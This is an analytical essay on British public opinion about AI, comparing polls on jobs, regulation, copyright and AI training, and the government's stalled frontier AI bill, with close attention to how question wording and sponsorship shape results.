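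It proposes earning trust by showing results. It suggests that ministers talk about shorter waits for appointments instead of the performance of algorithms, publish evaluations of AI in public services, train workers, and hold open days at places that use AI. It also calls for the government to deal with the risks of frontier models and to spend more on existing regulators than the £10 million it had allocated so far. But it opposes a single, all-encompassing AI bill, and warns that heavy rules could slow useful products.

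In UK Compass, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their December 2025 survey. They argue that many people worry about AI because they understand it, so explaining it to them won't help. They found that 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. They see this distrust as a reasonable response to weak rules and argue that stronger rules would reduce it. They want an independent regulator that can investigate and punish companies. In describing their methods, they say who ran the survey but not who paid for it. They also advise campaigners on how to win support for regulation.

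Much of the disagreement is about whether people would worry less about AI if they used it more. The Tony Blair Institute found that 56% of workers who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Frequent users remained more positive after the Institute allowed for differences in age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity.

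The Institute accepts that the relationship could run the other way, because people who like AI are more likely to try it. It says the finding matters whatever the cause, but its own recommendations depend on the cause. If optimism leads people to use AI, then sceptics who are persuaded to use it might remain sceptical. The Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys give some reason to expect this, since concern about particular uses of AI rose between 2022 and 2024 while chatbots were spreading quickly.

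Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights conclude that familiarity with AI doesn't reassure people. They divided the public into six groups. In three of them, more than 80% of people had used AI, but the share who were concerned was 27%, 46% and 81%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had used people's concern and excitement to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in concern. In the same survey, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who hadn't, which supports the Institute's position.

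Polling on AI in medicine suggests that safeguards can change people's minds faster than familiarity with AI does. In spring 2024 Public First asked UK adults about using AI to diagnose patients, and Dupont and colleagues report that 38% were in favour and 35% against. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the diagnosis and to 65% if patients had a choice. More than two-thirds were opposed if patients had no choice. A law could impose both safeguards, and neither requires people to learn how AI works.

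### Jobs and the King's College London study

The growth plan's weakest point with the public is probably jobs. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents the first findings from a new tracker on the subject. The polling company Opinium carried out the interviews between 16 and 29 April 2026 with four samples:

- 2,000 people aged 16 or over across the UK, including 1,215 workers
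- 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 in Great Britain
- 1,000 university students in Great Britain
- 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses with more than ten employees

Most of the public (69%) and most employers (63%) were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. Among the public, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and cause widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminated. Among employers, the figures were 37% and 49%. When Opinium asked what would happen if AI caused widespread job losses, half the public expected something worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving before workers could recover. On a separate question, 22% thought AI would eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest.

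Workers were less worried about their own jobs, with 38% worried that AI would replace them and 55% not worried. A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute found that fewer than 2% expected AI to take their job, but it asked only about the next 12 months.

These answers can be consistent, since a nurse may be right to think that her own job is secure and that office workers' jobs are at risk. But people also seem to think more highly of themselves than of others when it comes to AI. Opinium asked half the sample whether AI tools were worsening people's ability to think for themselves, and 60% said they were. When it asked the other half about their *own* ability, only 27% said so. Part of that gap arises because 18% of the second group said they didn't use AI tools, but the rest is hard to explain unless many people overrate themselves or underrate others.

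Some evidence from employers supports the worry about jobs. Of those whose organisations used AI, 22% had cut roles or reduced hiring specifically because of it. Half of all employers said that needing fewer staff because of AI would be a straightforward business decision or a positive step.

Employers and workers also disagree about whether AI is delivering what Starmer promised. Among employers using AI, 86% said it had improved productivity, but only 33% of workers who used it said it made them better at their jobs. These are different questions, since a worker who writes the same report in half the time is more productive but no better at writing reports. Managers also have an incentive to believe that a system they paid for works.

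Public opinion on who will gain from AI may be the most awkward result for the government. When King's College London asked about AI's expected economic benefits, 65% of the public said they would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Just 7% thought society would share them fairly, and 6% thought they would go mainly to workers who became more productive. Public First found something similar in 2024. The benefits people recognised most often were faster scientific progress and higher productivity, while only 5% chose higher wages. Someone can therefore accept everything Starmer said about growth and still expect to gain little herself, and more evidence that AI raises productivity won't persuade her because she already believes it does.

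### Regulation, retraining and taxes

King's College London also gave people pairs of statements and asked which was closer to their view. The table shows the share who chose each statement, and the rest didn't know.

| Choice | Public | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, or leave them free to develop AI quickly | 66% to 13% | 66% to 29% |
| Protect jobs, or encourage firms to adopt AI for the sake of growth | 53% to 22% | 48% to 47% |
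| The government guarantees retraining, or individuals keep up their own skills | 53% to 27% | 51% to 43% |
| Tax firms that replace workers, or let firms adopt AI without extra taxes | 53% to 21% | 49% to 43% |
| Workers get higher pay if AI makes them more productive, or employers keep the gains | 58% to 16% | 58% to 36% |

For the public's figure in the second row, King's gives 55% in a headline but 53% in the chart below it. The chart's figures add up to 100%, so 53% is presumably right.

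Among people who chose a side, 84% of the public and 69% of employers wanted close regulation. The overall figure was 66% for both groups, partly because hardly any employers said "don't know". Even so, employers, who buy and use these systems, would accept slower innovation in return for closer control by more than two to one.

The student sample offers some evidence on whether using AI makes people less worried about it. Among students, 77% use AI for their studies at least a few times a month, and 47% think it is positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the public. Yet 63% want close regulation. Among those who chose a side, the figure was 70% for students and 84% for the public, though students also differ from the public in many ways besides their use of AI. Even if a ministerial campaign to get more people using AI succeeded completely, a large majority could still favour regulation.

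A weakness of the retraining question is that it leaves out what a guarantee would cost and who would pay. To support the tax, by contrast, respondents had to accept slower adoption of AI. Support was 53% for both, so the drawback doesn't seem to have put many people off, perhaps because companies would pay the tax.

YouGov asked the British public about a simpler tax on AI, after the BBC reported a technology entrepreneur's call to tax work done by AI instead of humans. It found 47% in favour and 20% against, with support highest among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters. A third of respondents took neither side. Among the rest, 70% supported the tax, almost the same as the 72% in the King's survey, where overall support was 53%. Promising to spend the money on retraining may therefore add little to the tax's appeal.

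Neither question included a tax rate or a way for the tax office to tell that a machine had replaced a worker. A company that hires fewer graduates than it would have without AI has arguably replaced some people, but nobody could identify them. The polls show that people like the principle of making firms pay, but a real proposal would probably lose some supporters once they saw the details.

### Why was one survey more hopeful?

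Public First's spring 2024 survey found more optimism about AI than later surveys did. According to ITIF, 39% expected AI to make things better for society, while 31% expected it to make things worse. For themselves, 29% expected AI to make things better, 18% expected it to make things worse, and 40% expected no impact. In the King's College London survey two years later, 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed.

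Sponsorship probably doesn't explain Public First's positive results. Public First worked with the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation. But the Tony Blair Institute also wants faster adoption, and its results were gloomy. A few months after Public First's survey, the government's tracker, which no think tank sponsored, found 43% positive and 33% negative about AI's effect on society. Public First's figures did not stand out from the government's, as they should have if sponsorship had distorted them.

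The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the publicity. ITIF announced that Britons were more optimistic than not about AI, but added that they worried about jobs and misinformation. It could have led with the same survey's finding that 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep to the current pace and 10% wanted to speed up.

Some of the gap is due to timing. The share of people who told the ONS that AI would not benefit them rose by 7 points between August 2025 and June 2026, so opinion has probably become more negative. But the earlier polls don't fit a simple decline. In November 2023, before Public First's hopeful result, YouGov found twice as many pessimists as optimists, while Savanta found more optimists than pessimists in the same week.

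Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Ipsos asked whether AI is a risk or an opportunity for the economy, which mainly brings jobs to mind. Asking whether AI will make society better also prompts people to think of medicine and science. Public First's respondents were as worried about jobs as people in other polls, with 66% thinking it likely that AI would increase unemployment. At least one in twenty of them must have expected both higher unemployment and a better society.

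They were also no less keen on regulation. Dupont and colleagues found that 76% wanted the government to immediately require labels on AI-generated content, 70% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm, and 68% wanted them to disclose details such as their safety testing. Only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, and 40% called that a bad idea. 56% also agreed that Britain should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences, but this hardly weakens the other results, since few people will say they want to move carelessly.

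Data centres are central to the growth plan, but they came up in the same survey only as something to monitor. 63% wanted the government to keep track of data centres or advanced chips that could help to develop advanced AI. People who support such monitoring could still either welcome a new data centre in their town or oppose its planning application.

### How the wording changes a trade-off

Public First and King's both asked people to choose between speed and safety, with very different results:

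| Survey | The case for speed | The case for safety | Chose speed | Chose safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, spring 2024 | The UK should "seek to stay at the technological frontier" and have the most powerful systems in the world | The UK should develop AI responsibly, even if that means "letting other countries like China take the lead" | 39% | 43% |
| King's, April 2026 | AI companies should be free to go "as fast as possible", "even if that risks unintended harm" | AI companies should be "closely regulated", "even if that slows down development and innovation" | 13% | 66% |

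Safety led by 4 points in the Public First survey and by 53 in the King's survey, but the two questions offered different choices. In Public First's question, choosing safety meant giving China the lead, while in King's it meant only slower innovation. Public First mentioned no downside to speed and even offered a benefit, whereas King's warned of harm. King's also asked about companies, which few people trust, while Public First asked about the country.

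The surveys were two years apart, so some of the change could be real. But the wording also matters, as Public First found when it asked the same people two questions about speed. Only 10% wanted to accelerate the development of advanced AI, yet 39% chose to develop new systems rapidly when the alternative was China in the lead. At least 29% therefore chose rapid development in that case without wanting to speed up in general. The two answers can be consistent, since a person may want every country to slow down but want Britain to keep up if others don't.

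Neither question describes the government's choice very well. The leading frontier developers are mostly American, so a British law would do little to decide whether China overtakes them, and Public First's version probably exaggerates the drawbacks of safety. The King's version makes speed look reckless by presenting it as development as fast as possible whatever the harm, which hardly any minister would defend. Most people seem willing to give up some innovation for closer control of AI companies, but many would hesitate if they thought a hostile country would benefit.

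A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by splitting one sample at random into four groups. All four would choose between fast development and close regulation. One group would read a warning that regulation might let China take the lead, one a warning that speed might cause harm, one both warnings, and one neither. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much each warning changes people's choices.

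## The dispute over copyright and AI training

Developers train AI models on billions of texts, pictures, songs and films, many of them under copyright. Under British law, a company needs a licence from the copyright owner to copy protected works in the UK for commercial AI training, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains. In December 2024 the government proposed to reverse this by letting developers copy a work unless its owner had objected, an arrangement known as an opt-out. The proposal was part of the same push for growth as the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month later.

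Developers say they need so much material that they could never negotiate for all of it. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* cites Anthropic's argument, in a lawsuit by music publishers, that it could not license enough content to train its models "at any price". Developers can also train in countries with looser laws. Artists answer that an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on them. A songwriter would have to know that companies were copying her songs and find a way to object, and if she failed, she might have to compete with music made by the resulting model.

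### The consultation and the campaign

The government consulted on the proposal from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options:

- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases
- let developers copy works without a licence, with no opt-out
- let developers copy works unless the owner opts out, and make them more open about what they use (the government's preferred option)

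Opponents had organised before the consultation began. On 16 December, publishers, music companies, picture agencies and authors' societies launched the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. Its members included the owners of the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail*, the *Telegraph* and the *Financial Times*. Much of the national press therefore had a financial interest in a dispute it was also reporting. In February, 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles, read in order, demand that the government not legalise "music theft" to benefit AI companies, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted Works* (2025).

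The proposal had little support elsewhere. Some technology companies expected so many copyright owners to opt out that Britain's rules would end up stricter than its competitors'. According to Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?*, the biggest problem was probably that nobody had yet built reliable tools for recording and enforcing opt-outs.

### The Lords and the Data Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was already going through Parliament and originally had nothing to do with AI training. Beeban Kidron, an independent peer and former film director, used it to press for transparency, arguing that copyright owners can't enforce their rights if they don't know who has copied their work. The Lords added her amendments, but the Commons removed them.

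On 12 May 2025, the Lords voted for a new version, after more than 400 artists, media leaders and businesses had written to Starmer in support of it. The new version would have made AI companies disclose the copyright material they had used, and BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025) adds that it gave enforcement powers to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Ministers removed it within days by citing financial privilege, the Commons' right to the final say on public money.

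Kidron then removed the commitment to pay for enforcement. She told peers that her next amendment required the government to bring forward transparency rules within six months of reporting on the issue (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025). The Lords passed it by 287 votes to 118 on 19 May, their third defeat of the government on the subject (Global Legal Post, *House of Lords demands more protection for copyright holders against AI*). The Commons overturned this amendment too.

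Ministers argued that copyright belonged in later legislation, at one stage a wider AI bill, rather than in the Data Bill. By June, copyright was the only issue holding up the bill. On 4 June a minister warned peers that the whole bill could fall if they insisted again. The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June without a duty to disclose training data. In return, the government had nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic assessment of the options.

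### What the government decided

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, the UK government dropped the opt-out as its preferred way forward and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the change would help both the economy and the public. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said "We have listened", but also that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Advanced Television's *UK begins AI copyright backdown* (2026).

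The artists kept the existing law but did not get the transparency duty. Ministers proposed to develop "best practice" on disclosure with the industry and to watch how other countries' rules worked. They rejected a broad exception without an opt-out but did not rule out narrower ones, such as one for research. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who organised the silent album, told Computer Weekly that the government was simply declining to make a decision.

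The government had still not made one by the autumn. In August, answering a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data, it said it was still considering what role transparency should play. On 13 October, the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to a minister because she could not tell who was responsible after a reorganisation of government departments. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face), which the government had promised for the summer.

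### Why the consultation was not a poll

The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the results from the 10,112 responses to the online form:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Licences in all cases | 88% |
| No change to the law | 7% |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% |
| Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference stated | 1.5% |

More than 1,400 other responses came by email and generally took the same side. Some news sites treated the responses as public opinion. MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* said "the UK public" backed tougher laws, and the headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said just 3% of the public agreed with the government.

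The consultation can't show either of these things. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those with the most to lose have the most reason to do so. The creative industries employ over 2.4 million people, according to the BPI, which represents record companies. If only one in 200 of them had used the online form, they would have outnumbered everyone who actually did. People with a mild preference for the opt-out, or no view at all, were very unlikely to respond.

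The large number of responses doesn't make the 88% a reliable measure of public opinion. The formula for a random sample would give it a margin of error of only ±0.6 points, but that accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and these respondents weren't randomly selected. Weighting wouldn't fix the problem either, because musicians who answered a consultation on copyright don't represent the views of plumbers of the same age and region.

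Over 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, used template letters or answers supplied by campaigners. Even if all of these had come through the online form and supported licensing, about four in five of the remaining responses would have supported it too. The mix of respondents is a larger problem than the templates. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions, and the overall result would have looked very different if more of the sector had responded.

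Ministers can still learn things from a consultation that they can't learn from a poll, such as whether an opt-out would work for a freelance photographer with 50,000 pictures online. Officials read every response for arguments like these, without using AI.

### What the polls found

Several organisations did poll the public properly, though nearly all of them favoured one side of the dispute. UK Music, which represents the music industry, paid for the earliest poll, and Whitestone Insight's *UK Music* (2024) gives the results. The poll from Reset Tech, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, came out at the launch of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, according to Meadows's *Society joins AI Coalition calling on government to protect copyright* (2024). Later, BPI's *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025) reported a survey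 of music listeners, and InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reported a poll for an academic publisher.

On the other side, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, published *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

| Who paid, and the pollster | When | Sample | Proposition | Result |
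|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Music, Whitestone Insight | 20–21 March 2024 | 2,110 UK adults | The law should stop AI training on an artist's music without their knowledge or permission | 80% agree |
| Reset Tech, YouGov | Released December 2024 | – | AI companies should have to pay royalties to creators whose work they train on | 72% |
| Reset Tech, YouGov | Released December 2024 | – | AI companies should have to publish all the information they trained their models on | 80% |
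| BPI, AudienceNet | Published April 2025 | Over 1,750 music listeners | AI should not use an artist's music or vocals without permission | 78.5% agree |
| BPI, AudienceNet | Published April 2025 | Over 1,750 music listeners | An AI system should list the music it trained on | 72.7% agree |
| Cambridge University Press & Assessment, YouGov | – | 2,221 adults | Companies should pay for content they have used from creators | 67% for, 9% against |
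| CCIA, Freshwater Strategy | Published February 2026 | – | The UK should allow AI models to learn from publicly available online content | Supporters lead by 14 points |

YouGov has also asked a question without an outside sponsor. *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) explained that scraping means automatically extracting content from publishers and artists to teach AI models "how to create similar content". YouGov put the question to 5,406 adults in Great Britain on 18 October 2024 and to 9,816 on 7 March 2026. The most popular of the five answers got 44% both times, and none of the other four changed by more than 4 points.

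Those 17 months included the consultation, the silent album, the artists' letter and the votes in the Lords. If the campaign had changed many people's minds about scraping, the second poll should have shown it.

### Each side's wording

None of the propositions that the rights-holders tested mentioned a drawback, so people could ask for royalties without hearing that AI tools might cost more or that developers might take their investment abroad. Some of the wording also made one answer sound like the decent one. One UK Music statement referred to companies using music without the artist's "knowledge or permission", and another described some AI-generated music as theft (77% agreed). YouGov's unsponsored question was milder, but its definition still suggested that AI would compete with artists, and it did not mention any benefit.

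Agreement with the BPI survey's nine statements ranged from 48.6% to 82.7%, so respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything. The lowest figure was for the only statement in favour of AI, which said that artists should be able to use AI tools as long as they stayed in control. The other eight all supported the BPI's case. The survey also sampled only people who listen to music, who may care more about musicians than other people do.

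CCIA's wording was more favourable to AI training. Its examples of public content were websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, not albums or novels, and "learn from" sounds more innocent than "scrape" or "ingest". When CCIA asked about stricter regulation, it mentioned that companies, talent or investment might leave, and a majority found this concerning.

The two sides' results contradict each other less than their press releases do. Someone can be happy for a chatbot to learn from blogs and forums and still think a record company should get paid for its catalogue. YouGov's experiments with slanted wording moved opinion by up to 18 points. If the wording of the Cambridge poll had shifted 18 points from the other side to the publisher's, correcting for it would still leave people who wanted companies to pay ahead by 49% to 27%. Majority support for payment is therefore probably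 real, although a question that also mentioned costs might have found less than the 67% and 72% in these polls.

The polls don't show how people want developers to pay. Parliament could let developers copy anything but require them to contribute to a fund for creators, an option the government's report considered. This would satisfy many people who want royalties, but artists would lose the right to refuse. The 72% support for royalties therefore can't be read as support for requiring licences in all cases.

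### How strongly people feel

The public's views on payment may be fairly firm, because people don't need to understand machine learning to think that companies should pay for what they use. The stability of YouGov's results also suggests this, although the total can stay the same when individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

Views on the details are probably weaker. According to the government's tracker, most people know little about how developers use data to train AI systems, and few are likely to have compared an opt-out with a licence before being polled. In the Cambridge poll, 24% took neither side even on the simple question of payment. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, which no party to the dispute funded, copyright infringement ranked well below weaker thinking skills among the drawbacks of chatbots.

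Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, also suggests that few people feel strongly enough to act. It asked for almost exactly what 80% had supported in the Reset Tech poll, but it opened in April 2026 and took until August to pass 10,000 signatures, a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. This is weak evidence because petitions depend heavily on publicity, although the artists' campaign had plenty of famous supporters.

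In CCIA's figures, supporters of training AI on online content led by 37 points among the 68% of voters who use AI assistants, but by only 14 points among all voters. Opponents must therefore have led by about 35 points among voters who don't. CCIA expects support to grow as more people use AI, but, as with the Tony Blair Institute's survey, people who already liked AI may be more likely to use it.

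CCIA also reports that 69% of AI users worry they would be at a disadvantage if the tools were no longer available, and presents this as a risk of stricter British rules. But British law already requires a licence for commercial training in the UK, and 68% of voters still use AI assistants. Developers often train their models abroad, so British users would not necessarily lose anything if the law stayed as it is.

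### Did public opinion move ministers?

Ministers proposed the opt-out despite UK Music's poll, which was nine months old, and Reset Tech's, which had come out the day before. By May 2025, sources close to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, were calling the opt-out only one of several options, according to Computer Weekly. By then the government had received more than 11,000 responses and was losing votes in the Lords. YouGov's figures suggest that public opinion hardly changed, so it can't explain the retreat by itself.

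Disclosure is a better test of whether ministers followed public opinion, because the public and the government wanted different things. In the Reset Tech poll, disclosure was at least as popular as payment. The Lords repeatedly added it to the bill, but ministers removed it each time and still had not introduced a disclosure duty in autumn 2026. If they had been following the polls, this would have been an obvious place to start, and it would not have required them to choose between an opt-out and licensing.

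In March 2026 the government gave three reasons for dropping the opt-out: strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. The consultation mostly reflected the organised campaign. The other two reasons, and the lack of technology for opt-outs, would have applied even if nobody had polled the public.

Public opinion may still have had an indirect effect. Campaigners told MPs working on the Data Bill about the 72% support for royalties. If voters had firmly backed the government, it could have dismissed the artists as a wealthy interest group. Ministers may also have worried about a fight with some of the country's best-loved musicians and most of its newspapers, regardless of the polls. The most likely explanation is that the campaign and the practical problems stopped the opt-out, and that public sympathy for artists made the campaign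 harder to ignore.

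## The promised law on frontier AI

At one stage in the copyright dispute, ministers told peers that copyright belonged in a wider AI bill. That bill was already late, and it had begun as a much narrower proposal. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, Labour said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Its manifesto had promised binding regulation, but the speech committed ministers only to seeking it and did not specify what developers would have to do.

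### How the bill slipped

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, wrote in Computer Weekly in spring 2026 that a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared. In *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, Perrigo (2025) linked the repeated delays to the government's struggle to revive the economy. Starmer had just launched his growth plan, and his position on regulation was "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it".

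In the first week of December 2025, Liz Kendall told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". She preferred to identify specific areas that needed rules, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker 2025), an article by an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. This did not address the original promise. Labour had never presented its frontier law as all-encompassing. The law was to cover a handful of companies, and the most powerful models are a specific area. Holmes points out that the government had listed frontier AI among the subjects that needed new primary legislation.

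In February 2026 a government spokesman, Lord Leong, told the Lords, "We will legislate where necessary, but we will do so carefully" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). A consultation that Holmes had expected in late 2025 had still not begun that spring, and the new session of Parliament opened in May without an AI bill. Holmes called for an AI bill again in a Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). On 16 July, four days before Burnham became prime minister, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

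Mondaq doesn't expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Ministers could act sooner, because a government can introduce a bill that no King's Speech has mentioned. Burnham made his own proposals in November 2026.

### What new powers would change

Perrigo describes a pre-election Labour pledge to write AISI into law and let it act as a regulator. AISI currently tests only the models that developers choose to share, and it can't order changes or rule that a model is too dangerous to release.

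A law requiring testing would fix only AISI's lack of access to models. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI, or perhaps keep it out of Britain, but it could still have ignored the results. For the tests to have consequences, somebody would need the power to order changes or block a release.

Giving that power to AISI could make developers less open with it. They presumably share unreleased models partly because AISI can't use the results against them, for example by stopping a launch. Parliament could give the power to a separate regulator instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

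A UK regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop an American company from training or releasing that model in the United States.

### Support for each measure

Four surveys asked about binding rules, a regulator or AISI's powers:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, solely about regulation.
- YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the figures.
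- YouGov also collected the answers for the December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. *UK AI Compass*, a shorter presentation of that survey, names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as a partner.
- Researchers at three European universities and a Korean institute designed a survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, including the UK. Social Europe (2026) published the results.

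| Measure | Survey | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt AI tools found to cause harm | Ada Lovelace Institute | 89% |
| Independent regulation of AI is important | Ada Lovelace Institute | 89% |
| Developers must prove systems safe before release | ControlAI | 87% |
| Stronger laws, not voluntary guidelines | Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights | 85% |
| Compulsory safety testing | Ada Lovelace Institute | 82% |
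| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | ControlAI | 82% |
| An independent authority for generative AI | Eleven-country survey | Over 80% |
| Real powers for AISI "or similar" | *UK AI Compass* | 78% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | ControlAI | 76% |
| A ban on AI that could escape its environment | ControlAI | 75% |
| AISI as a regulator | ControlAI | 74% |
| Licences for AI development | ControlAI | 71% |
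| A ban on AI that can improve itself | ControlAI | 63% |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | ControlAI | 60% |

Each measure has majority support, but people are nearly unanimous in supporting measures against tools that have already done harm and more divided about banning a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

### The three findings of 89%

Three different questions in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll had a result of 89%, so "the 89%" is ambiguous on its own. Two of them are in the table. In the third, 89% agreed that nobody should release an AI product without proof that it is safe, "even if this slows things down".

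The finding politicians quote most often is about independent regulation. Parker reports that 89% thought it important that AI is "regulated independently" and that 1% thought it not at all important. Holmes's article described this as 89% support for an independent regulator, and TechRound, a technology news site, added that the regulator would have enforcement powers. The poll does provide separate evidence of support for enforcement, since just as many people supported a power to halt harmful tools. But Britain already has independent regulators that deal with parts of AI, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, so someone content with them could have called independent regulation important without wanting a new body.

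The eleven-country survey is better evidence on that point, because it asked about creating an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. More than four in five people in the UK supported this, the highest share of any country, compared with around 60% in Italy and South Korea. No campaign group designed the questions. Social Europe dates the interviews to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, so some may have taken place after Labour won power. Either way, most of the UK public supported a new authority well before the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll.

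In the institute's poll, only 38% agreed that it is important to "keep up with other countries on AI" when the statement added "even if this means lighter rules". Parker takes this as a sign that people put safety first, and most probably do. But 89% agreed that nothing should go on sale until it is proved safe, so at least 27% must have agreed with both statements. Some of these people may have thought that one statement was about products and the other about national policy. Others probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

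Few people want companies to regulate themselves. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) gives this as the main finding of the institute's poll, but the closest figure that Parker reports is about trust in general, with 51% saying they do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. That majority is much smaller than the majorities for regulation, so many people who are neutral about the companies, or even trust them, must still want someone to check on them.

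When Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights asked people to choose, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. This is probably the best single figure on self-regulation, because a choice between two options is less likely to be skewed by people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. It doesn't show how many would be satisfied with a middle course, such as a voluntary code that the government could make binding if companies broke it.

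### Proof of safety and a ban

ControlAI's summary describes its questions without printing them in full, which makes the results harder to judge. For example, it reports that people consistently preferred "a government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach". If respondents read similar wording, that result was predictable, because few people would choose no regulation over protection from danger. A framework designed to prevent dangers might not succeed, however.

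The 87% who wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe may have had something like drug trials in mind. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because its users can ask it to do almost anything. ControlAI's poll can't show whether people want a strict or a looser version of this law. A strict version would stop the release of every new frontier model, including many that are far from being smarter than humans. The most popular idea in the poll could therefore restrict releases more than the least popular one. A looser version that required developers to pass a fixed set of tests would allow most releases and might not catch the dangers that worry people most.

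Support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI is less secure than support for requiring proof of safety. At least 27% of respondents wanted proof of safety but did not support the ban. Wording as slanted as that in YouGov's experiment on the human rights convention could by itself explain the majority for a ban, but not the majority for proof of safety.

Support for the ban had also not grown since October 2023, when 60% backed a treaty to the same effect in ControlAI's first YouGov poll. The share who trusted technology chief executives fell slightly, from 12% to 9%, but the wording of the two questions may have differed. Between the polls, chatbots had become much more capable and far more people had used them, but neither change seems to have affected opinion on a ban.

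Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them", and argued for narrow rules that would apply only to the most powerful models. The poll gives good support for the narrow rules. A writer for the technology site BGR accepted the case for safety but called a British ban "a futile endeavor", since other countries would build the technology anyway. ControlAI's published results don't show how many of the 60% would still want a ban in that case. In 2024, when Public First raised the prospect of China taking the lead, people split almost evenly between speed and safety.

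### AISI and the government's competence

Two of the surveys asked about AISI by name, or nearly so. In ControlAI's poll, 82% supported compulsory testing by AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll found the same level of support for compulsory testing eleven months later, so naming AISI seems to have made little difference. It was still called the AI Safety Institute in January 2025, and many respondents may have known only that reassuring name. None of these surveys reported how many people had heard of it.

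The 78% figure in *UK AI Compass* is even less specific to AISI, because respondents could have had any similar body in mind. "Real powers" could also mean anything from demanding documents to shutting down a company's product.

The closest finding on the government's competence is that 80% distrust its ability to control AI. Of the whole sample, 48% had no trust at all in that ability, 31% not too much, and 18% at least some. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights compare the 80% with an Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 59% for distrust of government in general, but the two figures come from different surveys.

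They also argue that people think the government is capable of acting but too close to the industry. The second claim is well supported, since 84% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll were concerned about the government "putting the needs of the technology sector ahead of the public". The first claim fits badly with their own question, which was about ability. Their evidence for it comes mainly from focus groups, in which some people described ministers as captured by the companies. Someone who says they don't trust the government to control AI could mean that officials don't understand it, that ministers don't want to control it, or that no government could.

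None of these surveys distinguished between those possibilities or asked whether AISI's staff have the expertise to oversee developers. A poll by Opinium for Nesta, an innovation charity, found that 40% trust the public sector to use AI responsibly, but using AI, for example to run a chatbot in a benefits office, is a different task from inspecting a frontier model.

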